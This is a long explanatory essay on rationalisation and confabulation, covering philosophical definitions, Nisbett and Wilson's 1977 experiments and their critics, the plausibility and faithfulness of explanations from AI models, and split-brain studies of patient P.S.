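# Reasons given after the fact: rationalisation in human decisions and in explanations of AI models

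## What it means to give a reason after the fact

Rationalisation means explaining a decision by a consideration that counts in its favour but did not produce it. Psychologists have looked for it in human choices for more than a century. More recently, machine learning researchers have raised a similar worry about explanations of AI models, particularly "black boxes", models that are too complicated for people to follow or whose workings the owner keeps secret. Anyone can judge whether a reason sounds good, but finding out whether it produced the decision requires evidence of how the decision was made, which is much harder to get.

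In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), someone vacuums the house at seven on a Saturday morning. They know that there will be no time later in the day and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but perhaps only one of these considerations influenced them. Suppose it was the prospect of annoying the neighbour. That is the operative reason, the consideration or factor that produced the decision. The lack of time later is a justifying reason, a consideration that counts in favour of a decision whether or not it produced it.

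When the neighbour asks why, the person answers, "I won't have time later." If the person remembers vacuuming out of spite, this is a lie. If the person believes the answer, it is confabulation, a false account that someone sincerely believes. Either way, it is also a rationalisation, because the person presents a reason that would justify the vacuuming as the reason they did it. A sincere but mistaken "I must have been half asleep" would be confabulation without rationalisation, since being half asleep is not a reason to vacuum. If both spite and a lack of time later moved the person, which is probably common, the answer is true but incomplete.

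Other writers define these terms differently. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, treats both confabulations and rationalisations as explanations that people sincerely believe, which excludes lies. In a summary of that paper, Jefferson (2019) says that people confabulate to explain what they did and rationalise to justify it.

"Operative reason" also covers both considerations that a person weighed and influences that the person never noticed, which philosophers often insist on keeping apart. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, imagines a Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit while his moods push the marks up and down. He finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, but in another mood he might have found it imaginative. Sandis holds that Moody's reason for the mark really was the pedestrian reference, and that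 the mood explains only why he saw it that way. That seems right as a description of what Moody had in mind. But a student who asks why the essay got a C when it might have got a B needs to hear about the mood, which Moody's honest answer leaves out.

### One word, two meanings

The word "rationalisation" in its suspicious sense comes from the physician Ernest Jones, who read a short paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" to the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in April 1908. In *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, Jones (1913) wrote that nobody will admit to a deliberately irrational act, so people cover any act that looks like one with "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". Jones at first wanted to call explanations mainly for private use "evasions" and those mainly for the public "rationalisations", but he conceded that there is no sharp line between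 them and that one word might do for both. Sigmund Freud, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), called "rationalisation" "an indispensable term".

One of Jones's arguments that the stated reasons were false is historical. For centuries doctors had treated hysteria with valerian and asafoetida, on the theory that the womb wandered about the body and that a foul smell would drive it back into place. The theory died out, but doctors went on prescribing the drugs. Teachers of neurology, who needed a reason to give their students, came up with the explanation that the drugs were "antispasmodics". This history shows that the new reason did not start the practice, but it shows much less about any one doctor in 1908. Such a doctor may have prescribed valerian because a teacher had called it an antispasmodic, in which case that was the doctor's real reason, though a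 bad one.

Jones's example from religion has a better structure. A man who grew up among Baptists examines the arguments for their doctrine and finds them overwhelming, while a man who grew up among Catholics hears the same arguments and scorns them. If upbringing predicts the verdict and the arguments do not, upbringing is affecting it in a way neither man mentions. Later experiments make much the same comparison with proper controls. Jones had no figures, though, and elsewhere he relied on a far worse test. He took a person's resistance to inquiry as a sign that the true origin was hidden, but people who know why they acted can also find the question annoying.

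In philosophy, "rationalization" also has a neutral meaning. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in a 1963 essay that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), used the word for any explanation of an action that gives the agent's own reason for it. Such an explanation can be true. For Davidson, a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone pulls weeds because they want a beautiful lawn and think that weeding will help.

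Davidson then pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, but not do it for that reason. He argued that the reason must also have caused the action. Philosophers influenced by the later Wittgenstein had held that giving a reason redescribes an action so that it fits a familiar pattern. Davidson agreed, but thought this did not explain the word "because". The vacuuming, for example, fits the pattern of a busy Saturday just as well as that of a feud. The experiments on rationalisation depend on something like Davidson's view, because they look for operative reasons by looking for causes. However, psychologists follow Jones in how they use the word "rationalisation".

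### Later in time, or cut off from the decision

Another of Davidson's examples helps clarify the phrase "after the fact". A man comes home and flips a switch to turn on the light, unknowingly alerting a prowler that somebody is home. We can extend the story so that the next morning a police officer tells him about the prowler and asks why he turned on the light. He could answer "I wanted to see where I was going" or "I wanted to frighten off the prowler". Both answers would come hours after the act, but only the first is true. The second cannot be, because he didn't know about the prowler when he flipped the switch. It would have been an excellent reason to turn on the light, but he would be constructing it from information that played no part in his decision.

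An account can be after the fact because it comes later in time, which is all that "post hoc" strictly means, or in the more damaging sense that it is produced without drawing on the process it describes. Coming later does not make an account false, though it gives memory time to fade, and people may fill the gap with guesses. An account can also be disconnected from a decision without coming after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry imagines a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She could have her speech about child obesity ready before she makes up her mind.

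An explanation given without access to how the decision was made is more likely to be false, but it can still be true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people explaining their own choices often rely on general theories about what causes what, rather than observing their own thinking. These theories are often correct. A person who puts on a coat and says "because it was cold" may be remembering the reason or inferring it, and will usually be right either way.

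The definition of confabulation remains in dispute. In a 2017 summary of her paper *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti divides existing definitions into those that require a false belief and those that require only an ill-grounded one. A lucky guess about one's own motives counts as confabulation only under the second kind. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) adds that people who confabulate can be right about their own attitudes, such as what they prefer, and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

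### Plausible and faithful

Research on language software distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces its audience, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what produced the decision. An explanation can have either without the other. In every cell of this table, the person vacuumed early because they wanted to annoy the neighbour.

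| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "I wanted to annoy the man next door", to a friend who has heard all about the feud | The same words, to a colleague who has only ever seen the speaker being kind |
| **Unfaithful** | "I won't have time later" | "I had no idea how early it was", beside a ringing alarm clock |

The top row has the same sentence twice. Plausibility depends on who is listening, and faithfulness does not.

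In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) concluded that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine software that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but in fact highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the meaningful words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached its answers.

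Jacovi and Goldberg write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might read such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

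Plausibility and faithfulness are distinct properties, but they may still be related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them in explanations written by language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, itself a language model, graded the plausibility. The sample was small, and the researchers urge caution. The comparison is also across models, and larger models tended to write better explanations, so it gives little help in choosing between two explanations from the same model.

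Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always be able to find some input on which a given method fails. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular use. It seems fair to judge people's reasons the same way. "I won't have time later" is a partly faithful explanation if time and spite both influenced the decision.

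### How an experiment can catch a false reason

A reason can sound right without being what produced the choice, so researchers need independent evidence of the cause. They usually get it by varying one factor and measuring how much people's choices change. They then ask people for their reasons and compare these with the measured effect. Nisbett and Wilson did this with identical pairs of stockings. Their position on a table influenced which pair shoppers chose, but the shoppers praised the knit.

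A marketing trial that Sandis quotes from Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) follows nearly the same plan. The Color Research Institute gave housewives three boxes of detergent to try for a few weeks and asked which was best for delicate clothing. The women found the detergent in the yellow box too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. Many complained that the one in the mainly blue box left clothes looking dirty. They described the third, in a box whose colours the institute considered well balanced, with words like "fine" and "wonderful". All three boxes held the same detergent, so a difference in strength cannot have produced the verdicts, and the packaging is the obvious remaining explanation. The size of the effect is unclear because the quoted passage gives no figure, only the word "overwhelmingly".

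Suppose a researcher shows a scarf to 200 people, placing it on the right of a table for 100 of them, picked at random, and on the left for the others. Sixty people choose the scarf when it is on the right and 40 when it is on the left, and nobody mentions position when explaining their choice. If we ignore chance differences between the groups, position changed the rate of choosing the scarf by 20 percentage points. So at least 20 of the 60 people who chose it on the right would not have chosen it on the left, and their explanations left out a factor that changed their decision.

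More than 20 of the 60 choices may have depended on position. All 60 could have, if none of those people would have chosen the scarf on the left. If being on the right never puts anybody off, the number is exactly 20, and the other 40 people would have chosen the scarf wherever it lay.

One of the 60 women might say she liked the feel of the wool. On these figures, the probability that position made the difference for her is at least one in three and could be as high as one. She may be among the 20, or she may be telling the truth, and the experiment cannot show which. Even if position had no effect, about half of the participants would have picked from the right-hand side, so picking from the right does not show that position influenced someone's choice. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* makes this mistake when it reasons that most people in the stocking experiment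 picked pairs toward the right "and so were influenced" by position.

A stated reason can also be true even if the person leaves out another cause. The feel of the wool may have influenced the choice along with the position. To rule that out, the researcher has to control the feel as well, which identical goods make possible. Even then, a shopper may have felt a difference that was not there and acted on it, which is the same complaint Sandis makes about Professor Moody. A result of zero is also ambiguous, because a factor that attracts some people and repels as many others has no effect on average.

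Nobody can rerun the same Saturday morning with the neighbour away on holiday to see whether a person would decide differently, but researchers can do something close to this with a computer model. They can erase the words that an explanation marks as important, run the model again on what remains, and see whether the decision changes.

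## Stockings, word pairs and a swinging cord: the 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson

In the mid-1970s, social psychologists assumed that their experiments changed what people did by leading them to draw some inference about themselves, but the participants did not remember drawing it. In one study from 1966, volunteers took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first swallowed a dummy pill and were told it would cause palpitations and trembling hands. The researchers expected these volunteers to blame the pill for their symptoms of fear, and so to put up with more shock. They took four times as much current as the others, but only three of the 12 said they had thought of the pill in this way. A typical volunteer guessed that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

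Richard Nisbett had helped run that study, and he and Wilson, both then at the University of Michigan, concluded that the volunteers had drawn the inference without knowing it. Another possibility is that nobody drew the inference and the theory was wrong. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, suspected that the 1977 paper served partly to protect the theory from this failure. Nisbett and Wilson's answer was that, whatever the volunteers had thought, something about the pill instructions must have made the difference between the groups, and the volunteers' explanations didn't mention the pill.

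### The three claims

Nisbett and Wilson argue for three conclusions:

1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment, a choice or any other response that involves inference. Sometimes they do not know that the stimulus existed, that they responded, or that any inference took place. Whatever introspective access they have is not enough to make their reports generally correct or reliable.
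2. People who explain a response may not consult a memory of how it came about. They may instead rely on theories they already hold about what causes what.
3. People's reports are sometimes correct, but even then the reason is not that they observed the process directly. They applied a theory that happened to be right.

The paper denies that people are always wrong about their reasons, though it is easy to misremember it as saying so. Its claim about correct reports is the boldest of the three. Nisbett and Wilson write "often" and "may" elsewhere, but here they mean every correct report. Establishing this claim requires evidence about people who reported their reasons correctly, because examples of mistaken reports can't show how correct ones come about.

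### Maier's two cords

Some of that evidence came from an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. He hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lay around the room. People soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. Most of them could not find the hardest solution on their own, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier would casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered around the room. The person typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

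Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. One answer was "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

Nisbett and Wilson doubt that this third remembered what had helped them, because of another of Maier's findings. Maier had established that a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help people solve the problem. Some participants saw him twirl the weight before he set the cord swinging. All of them said that the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. If people credit a useless hint over the real one when they have seen both, those who named the right hint may only have been naming the event that seemed most likely to have helped.

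The comparison is clever but not conclusive. The solution is a weight on a swinging cord, so seeing a weight twirl, which doesn't help on its own, might still help someone who then sees a cord swing. The participants' denial that the swinging cord helped is harder to explain away. Nisbett and Wilson don't say how many people saw both hints.

### Word pairs and the awareness ratio

In an experiment of their own, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs. They expected that learning "ocean-moon", for example, would make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Each of the eight cues they tried raised the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. They said that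 Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had influenced their answers, about a third of the students said that they probably had. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word, which is the number of people who report an influence divided by the number whom the cue influenced. Nobody can count the influenced people directly, so the researchers estimated their number by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the target word from the number of cued students who did.

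Some invented numbers show what the ratio can and cannot reveal. Suppose that 100 students learn "ocean-moon" and 100 do not, and that 20 of the cued students and 10 of the uncued students answer "Tide". If the groups are otherwise alike and the cue never puts anyone off Tide, it changed ten people's answers. Now suppose that five of the 20 say the cue influenced them. The awareness ratio is 5 divided by 10, or 50%, which sounds as though half of the influenced students knew about it. But the same ratio fits very different facts:

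| Invented case | Reports from the 10 whose answer the cue changed | Reports from the 10 who would have said "Tide" anyway | Awareness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report is correct | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Some are correct | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Every report is mistaken | 0 | 5 | 50% |

As with the scarf, comparing the groups cannot show which people were influenced, so the ratio supports conclusions about individuals only at the extremes. If nobody reports an influence, all ten influenced students missed it, and if 12 people report one, at least two of them are mistaken.

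In the real experiment, the ratios for the eight words ran from 0 to 244%, so both kinds of error occurred. We can learn little from the values in between, which must also have been unstable. If about half of the 81 students learned each cue, a rise from 10% to 20% is about four people, and one extra report would move the ratio by 25 percentage points.

Even if the word pair "ocean-moon" changed a student's answer, he could truthfully have said "My mother uses Tide", because his mother's habits could be why the pair brought Tide to mind at all. Nisbett and Wilson concede something like this when they write that their stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more.

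### Shoppers, and a teacher with an accent

Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident. They had set up stalls in shops, presented as a consumer survey, to test whether the smell of a garment affected people's opinion of it. They could not produce an effect with smell, but they noticed that people favoured whatever lay on the right. In one survey 378 passers-by judged four different nightgowns, and in the other 52 judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair of stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position unprompted. When the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard or were "dealing with a madman".

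Nisbett and Wilson admit that fear of looking silly could explain some of these denials, but it is less likely to explain the results of their experiment with a filmed teacher. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw a film in which he was pleasant and enthusiastic, and half saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both films. Most of those who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

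His manner had therefore changed how people heard his accent. Yet the students who saw the cold version denied this, and said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson write that these students "precisely inverted the true causal relationship". The experiment does show that the students were wrong to deny that his manner affected their ratings. But the researchers did not vary the accent, so it may also have affected how much the students liked him.

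People also cited influences that had made no difference. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. When a power saw ran outside a room where students were watching a documentary, 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect. But most students who watched the film out of focus said, correctly, that the focus had not affected their ratings.

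Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong in them, so the studies don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life. But they add that they were "highly unsuccessful in this attempted bias". Most of the stimuli they expected to have an effect had none, and many they expected to be harmless did have an effect. They predicted the effects no better than their participants reported them. This fits their argument, because if participants rely on common-sense theories about causes, psychologists who rely on the same theories should make the same mistakes.

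### Shared theories about causes

If someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the person has asked why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there. A stranger could have produced most of this answer, even though it feels like introspection to the person giving it.

On this account, people judge whether a cause is plausible by drawing on explicit rules (such as stopping when the light changes), assumptions from their culture, and patterns they have noticed in their own lives. If none of these helps, they look for something that resembles the effect. A fine knit seems like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings, while a place on a table does not.

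If that is right, outsiders who know only the bare facts of a situation should give the same explanations as the people in it. Bibb Latané and John Darley had already found something similar in their experiments on emergencies. People were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but they insisted that the others had not influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who had not taken part, those people also predicted that bystanders would make no difference.

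Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea more precisely. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how details like these would affect their own ratings. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

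| Rating | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. The readers were very inaccurate about their other ratings, and the observers were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson drew from this the general rule that a correct report is evidence of introspective awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer could be from a general description.

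This seems a sensible standard of proof, but someone who fails to meet it may still have introspective access. A person with a stone in their shoe and a friend who sees them limping may both give the right explanation, though only one of them can feel the stone. The mistakes that readers and observers shared are better evidence than their shared successes, because identical mistakes suggest a common source. But each correlation covers only five details, so the low ones are very rough estimates.

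The theory also implies that people will identify the true cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Someone who has just been hit by a stranger can say accurately why they dislike the stranger. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can partly describe how they weigh evidence, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to training, since these professionals may be reciting rules they learned. Explanations should become less accurate and more stereotyped after a delay, because people forget what was present at the time.

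### What people can know about their own minds

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to and sensing, and that they know more than any observer about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They call this knowledge of mental content. They think people lack access to mental process, the operations that lead from one content to the next. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. Likewise, Maier's professor probably pictured monkeys, and the picture may have helped, but Nisbett and Wilson think it was a step towards the solution rather than the process that solved the problem.

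The distinction leaves more room for self-knowledge than the paper's reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson allow that a person may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. So the person who vacuumed at seven in the morning could know that they meant to annoy the neighbour, even if they could not observe how that intention led them to fetch the vacuum cleaner. When we ask someone for their reasons, we often want to know only their intention.

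Smith and Miller thought the distinction was unusable because Nisbett and Wilson had not defined "process". They could therefore call any accurate report a report of content and any inaccurate one a failure to report process. Smith and Miller made a similar complaint about the theory as a whole. If wrong reports show that people lack access and right reports show that they guessed well, no report could count against the theory.

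The comparison with observers largely answers the complaint about the theory, because Nisbett and Wilson would be wrong if people regularly explained their own judgments better than well-informed observers could. The complaint about "process" is harder to answer. The psychologist Peter White pointed out in 1980 that anyone can break a process down into smaller ones, so there will always be some level at which a person cannot say what happened.

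### Averages and individuals

Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics, because Nisbett and Bellows had compared average reports with average effects. Averages can hide what individuals know about their own judgments. Suppose an applicant spills coffee, and half of the readers like her more for it while the other half like her less by the same amount. If they all report this correctly, the average effect and the average reported effect are both zero, and the comparison doesn't show that every reader was right.

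Smith and Miller therefore obtained the original data and compared each woman's ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they found small but significant correlations. Women who said that a detail had influenced them tended to be the ones who had given higher ratings on that item. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a woman who has just given a high rating could infer from it that the attractive details must have helped.

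A better method is to give each person many cases, so that researchers can calculate what influenced that person. MacCoun reviews several studies of this kind. In one, White asked participants how much they liked 32 fictitious people. Those who explained each judgment immediately were significantly more accurate on three of five traits than those who explained their judgments a week later. When White averaged across participants, as Nisbett and his colleagues had done, the advantage disappeared, as Smith and Miller's objection implies it would. Peter Wright and Peter Rip asked 140 high school students and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges. People described their own priorities more accurately than their relatives did, although the relatives knew them well and had done the same task.

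Other results supported Nisbett and Wilson. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end, their opinions about what had affected their mood differed widely from the statistical estimates, and outsiders guessed almost exactly what the women said. Wilson and two colleagues obtained similar results in 1982. But moods are not decisions, and summing up two months of them is a different task from explaining a choice made a minute ago. I would not expect people's skill at one task to tell us much about their skill at the other. Experiments published in 2025 on choices of homes and films found considerably better self-knowledge.

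In 1980, Nisbett and Lee Ross replied to the demand for repeated cases. They argued that people who rate 32 applicants can spot the pattern in their own behaviour as an observer would, without introspection. They also argued that "life itself has a between design", since we meet one warm teacher or one cold one, never the same man in both versions. The second point is true. Even a researcher would have needed both films to find out what the teacher's manner had done to the ratings, which explains why the students could not tell, but not why so few students said "I don't know".

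This may be partly because an experimenter had asked them. People in experiments often try to work out what answer the researcher wants, and Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, concluded that the 1977 data do not hold up once this is taken into account. The pressure is easy to see in the study of the noisy film, where the experimenter apologised for the poor conditions and then asked whether the noise had affected the ratings, but it is less clear how it would lead people to blame a teacher's accent.

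### Whether shelf position is a reason

The most damaging criticism of the stocking survey is that the interviewers asked about the wrong thing. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) set out four requirements for measuring what people know about their decisions. The question should be free of outside pressures such as the wish to look sensible, concern information that was relevant to the decision, come as soon as possible, and give people good cues for remembering. They argue, as Smith and Miller had before them, that the question about position does not meet the relevance requirement.

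Newell and Shanks reason that shoppers usually look at goods one at a time from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in 1978 that these shoppers had done so. Suppose a shopper follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer this one". All the pairs are identical, so she ends up with the one on the right. Position affects her choice only because it determines the order in which she looks. They conclude that she can correctly name quality as the basis of her decision and correctly deny that position influenced her. They compare her to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

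Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that the shoppers might be holding off from choosing the early garments, as people do when they shop around. If so, what mattered was that a pair was seen last, not that it was on the right, and an interviewer should have asked about that. Still, I think Newell and Shanks are too easy on the shopper. On their account, she finds the pairs equal in quality and then chooses by the rule about ties. If she then says she chose the last pair for its superior knit, she has left out what decided it. The apartment hunter is different because apartments differ, and the one she saw on Thursday may have been the best. But if researchers shuffled the order of viewings and found that people usually took whichever apartment they saw last, most of us would say that the order had influenced them, and would want to know about it before signing a lease. The rule also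 can't explain every choice, because some of the shoppers chose the left-most pair.

Position was therefore a cause of the choice, perhaps an indirect one, but nobody would offer it as a reason, because it does not count in favour of a pair of stockings. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks' article, a philosopher argues that identical stockings give a shopper no good basis for preferring one pair, so any reason she offers is bound to be wrong, and the survey is "a virtual invitation to confabulation". Concluding from it that people cannot introspect would be like judging their colour vision by a test in the dark. Introspection might be very reliable when people do have a reason for their choice. The philosopher admits that this would be hard to test, because researchers would need to know independently what the person's reason was.

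This limits what the stocking study can show, but the study is still relevant. The shoppers could have said that the pairs all seemed the same. Instead they gave reasons, which shows that people can offer a reason even when they have no good one, and that an outsider could not tell from the answer alone. Many real choices are also close to ties, such as a choice between two similar job candidates, and a small irrelevant influence is most likely to change the outcome when the options are that close.

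Newell and Shanks also make the much more contentious claim that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in general. In reply, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that poor measures of awareness weaken the evidence, but argued that the review understates how much there is.

Philosophers still debate the stockings experiment. *Telling Just What We Know*, published in the journal *Philosophy* in December 2025, argues that sceptics wrongly fault people for failing to detect what caused a mental process, when introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. It also objects that they equate introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and coming to prefer one without knowing what caused the preference.

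Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this. They wrote that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, and that finding out would require interrupting a process as it happened or coaching people in introspection. They considered such procedures theoretically interesting but remote from real life. If introspection is defined narrowly, the stocking survey may well not count against it. But the narrow definition does much less to defend the shopper's answer, because someone who asks "why did you choose that one?" is asking about causes, and nearly always asks after the choice is over.

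## Split-brain patients who explain what the other hemisphere did

The stocking survey showed that position affected shoppers' choices on average, but nobody could tell which shoppers it had affected. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux ran a test that avoided this problem. Their patient, a boy known as P.S., had undergone an operation for epilepsy that separated the two halves of his brain, so they could give one half a reason for a choice and hide that reason from the half that had to explain the choice.

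### The surgery and the test

The corpus callosum, the broad band of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres, can carry a seizure from one side of the brain to the other. Surgeons sometimes cut it when nothing else controls the seizures. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) report in *A Divided Mind* that the patient P.S. had severe convulsions at about age two, and that his seizures came back at ten and proved untreatable. Surgeons cut his corpus callosum completely in January 1976.

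Each eye takes in both sides of a scene, but the nerve fibres behind the eyes send everything to the left of where a person is looking to the right hemisphere, and everything to the right of it to the left hemisphere. The corpus callosum normally passes this information between the hemispheres. Split-brain patients get by in daily life by moving their eyes, which brings the whole scene to both hemispheres. To prevent this, LeDoux and Gazzaniga had P.S. stare at a dot while they flashed words or pictures to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too short a time for the eyes to move.

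In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand, although both can move the upper arms. So a patient who sees a picture on the left usually cannot name it, but can pick out a matching object with the left hand.

Gazzaniga described a famous test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). Each hemisphere saw a different picture, and the patient then pointed to the best match among small pictures in front of him.

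| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture received | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand used to answer | Right | Left |
| Match chosen | Chicken | Shovel |
| Control of speech | Yes | No |

The researchers then asked P.S. why he had chosen these pictures. In the version given in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014), he answered, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken", and added that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

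The snow scene was the operative reason for choosing the shovel. People do clean chicken sheds with shovels, so P.S. had given a justifying reason, and he seems to have believed it. His answer was therefore both a confabulation and a rationalisation. The experimenters knew the cause without inferring it from group averages, because they had supplied it themselves and knew which half of his brain had received it. They also had grounds for thinking that the speaking half had no information about it. When the key words of a question went only to his right hemisphere, P.S. could spell out the answer with Scrabble tiles, mostly using his left hand. LeDoux and colleagues found that on each of those trials he could not say what the key words were.

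The other half of his answer was true, since he had pointed to the chicken because of the claw. He gave the true reason and the false one together, apparently without noticing any difference. But the true reason doesn't show that he was observing his own thinking, because anyone who had seen the claw and the chicken would have said the same.

How P.S. understood the researchers' question is less clear. In a matching game, "why did you pick that?" can mean "how does it fit?", and a shovel does fit with chickens in the way he described. A patient who takes the question that way is explaining how the pictures match and may not be claiming to remember anything. Gazzaniga's article also reports only one answer, with no count of how often patients invented a reason or said they had no idea.

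### What the speaking hemisphere could have known

The test depends on the snow scene never having reached the half of the brain that controls speech, which recent work has made less certain. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. The patients could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides, which is the standard result. But they could recognise what had appeared, and where, at well above chance on both sides, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. According to a post on the Oxford University Press blog (2017), earlier researchers had relied on qualitative observations and had never measured how much the side of the picture affected each kind of response.

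Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that information can get across in other ways. One is "cross-cueing", in which one hemisphere notices a movement the other has produced, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face. In a 1971 study, a patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 that researchers had flashed to his right hemisphere, but he took steadily longer as the digits got larger because he was counting silently until one of the numbers "stood out". This works when there are only a few known possibilities, but it would be much harder to convey an unexpected snow scene this way.

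The two groups also summarise the 2017 results differently. Pinto's group reports that patients could recognise both the location and identity of a picture however they responded. According to Volz and colleagues, a patient answering with the "wrong" hand or in speech could report where the picture was but not what it was. Identity matters for P.S. because knowing only that something had appeared on the left would not have told him it was snow.

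Researchers from both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that patients can detect and locate things anywhere in their field of vision and can say so aloud. When patients in the early studies said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify what was there. The reviewers also agree that there isn't enough evidence to say whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

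Results from the newest patients fit the older account better. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one man whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of it in place. One of the three, a woman called T.J., was right 26 times out of 26 when she used the same hand to show where she had been touched. When she had to show the matching spot on the other hand, she was right 4 times out of 30, no better than guessing. The other two with a complete cut also failed to transfer touch between their hands. The man with the remnant made no mistakes in either version of the touch test and showed no sign of disconnection on the other tasks. Brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander and colleagues, 2025) also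 suggest that a small remnant is enough for full integration between the hemispheres.

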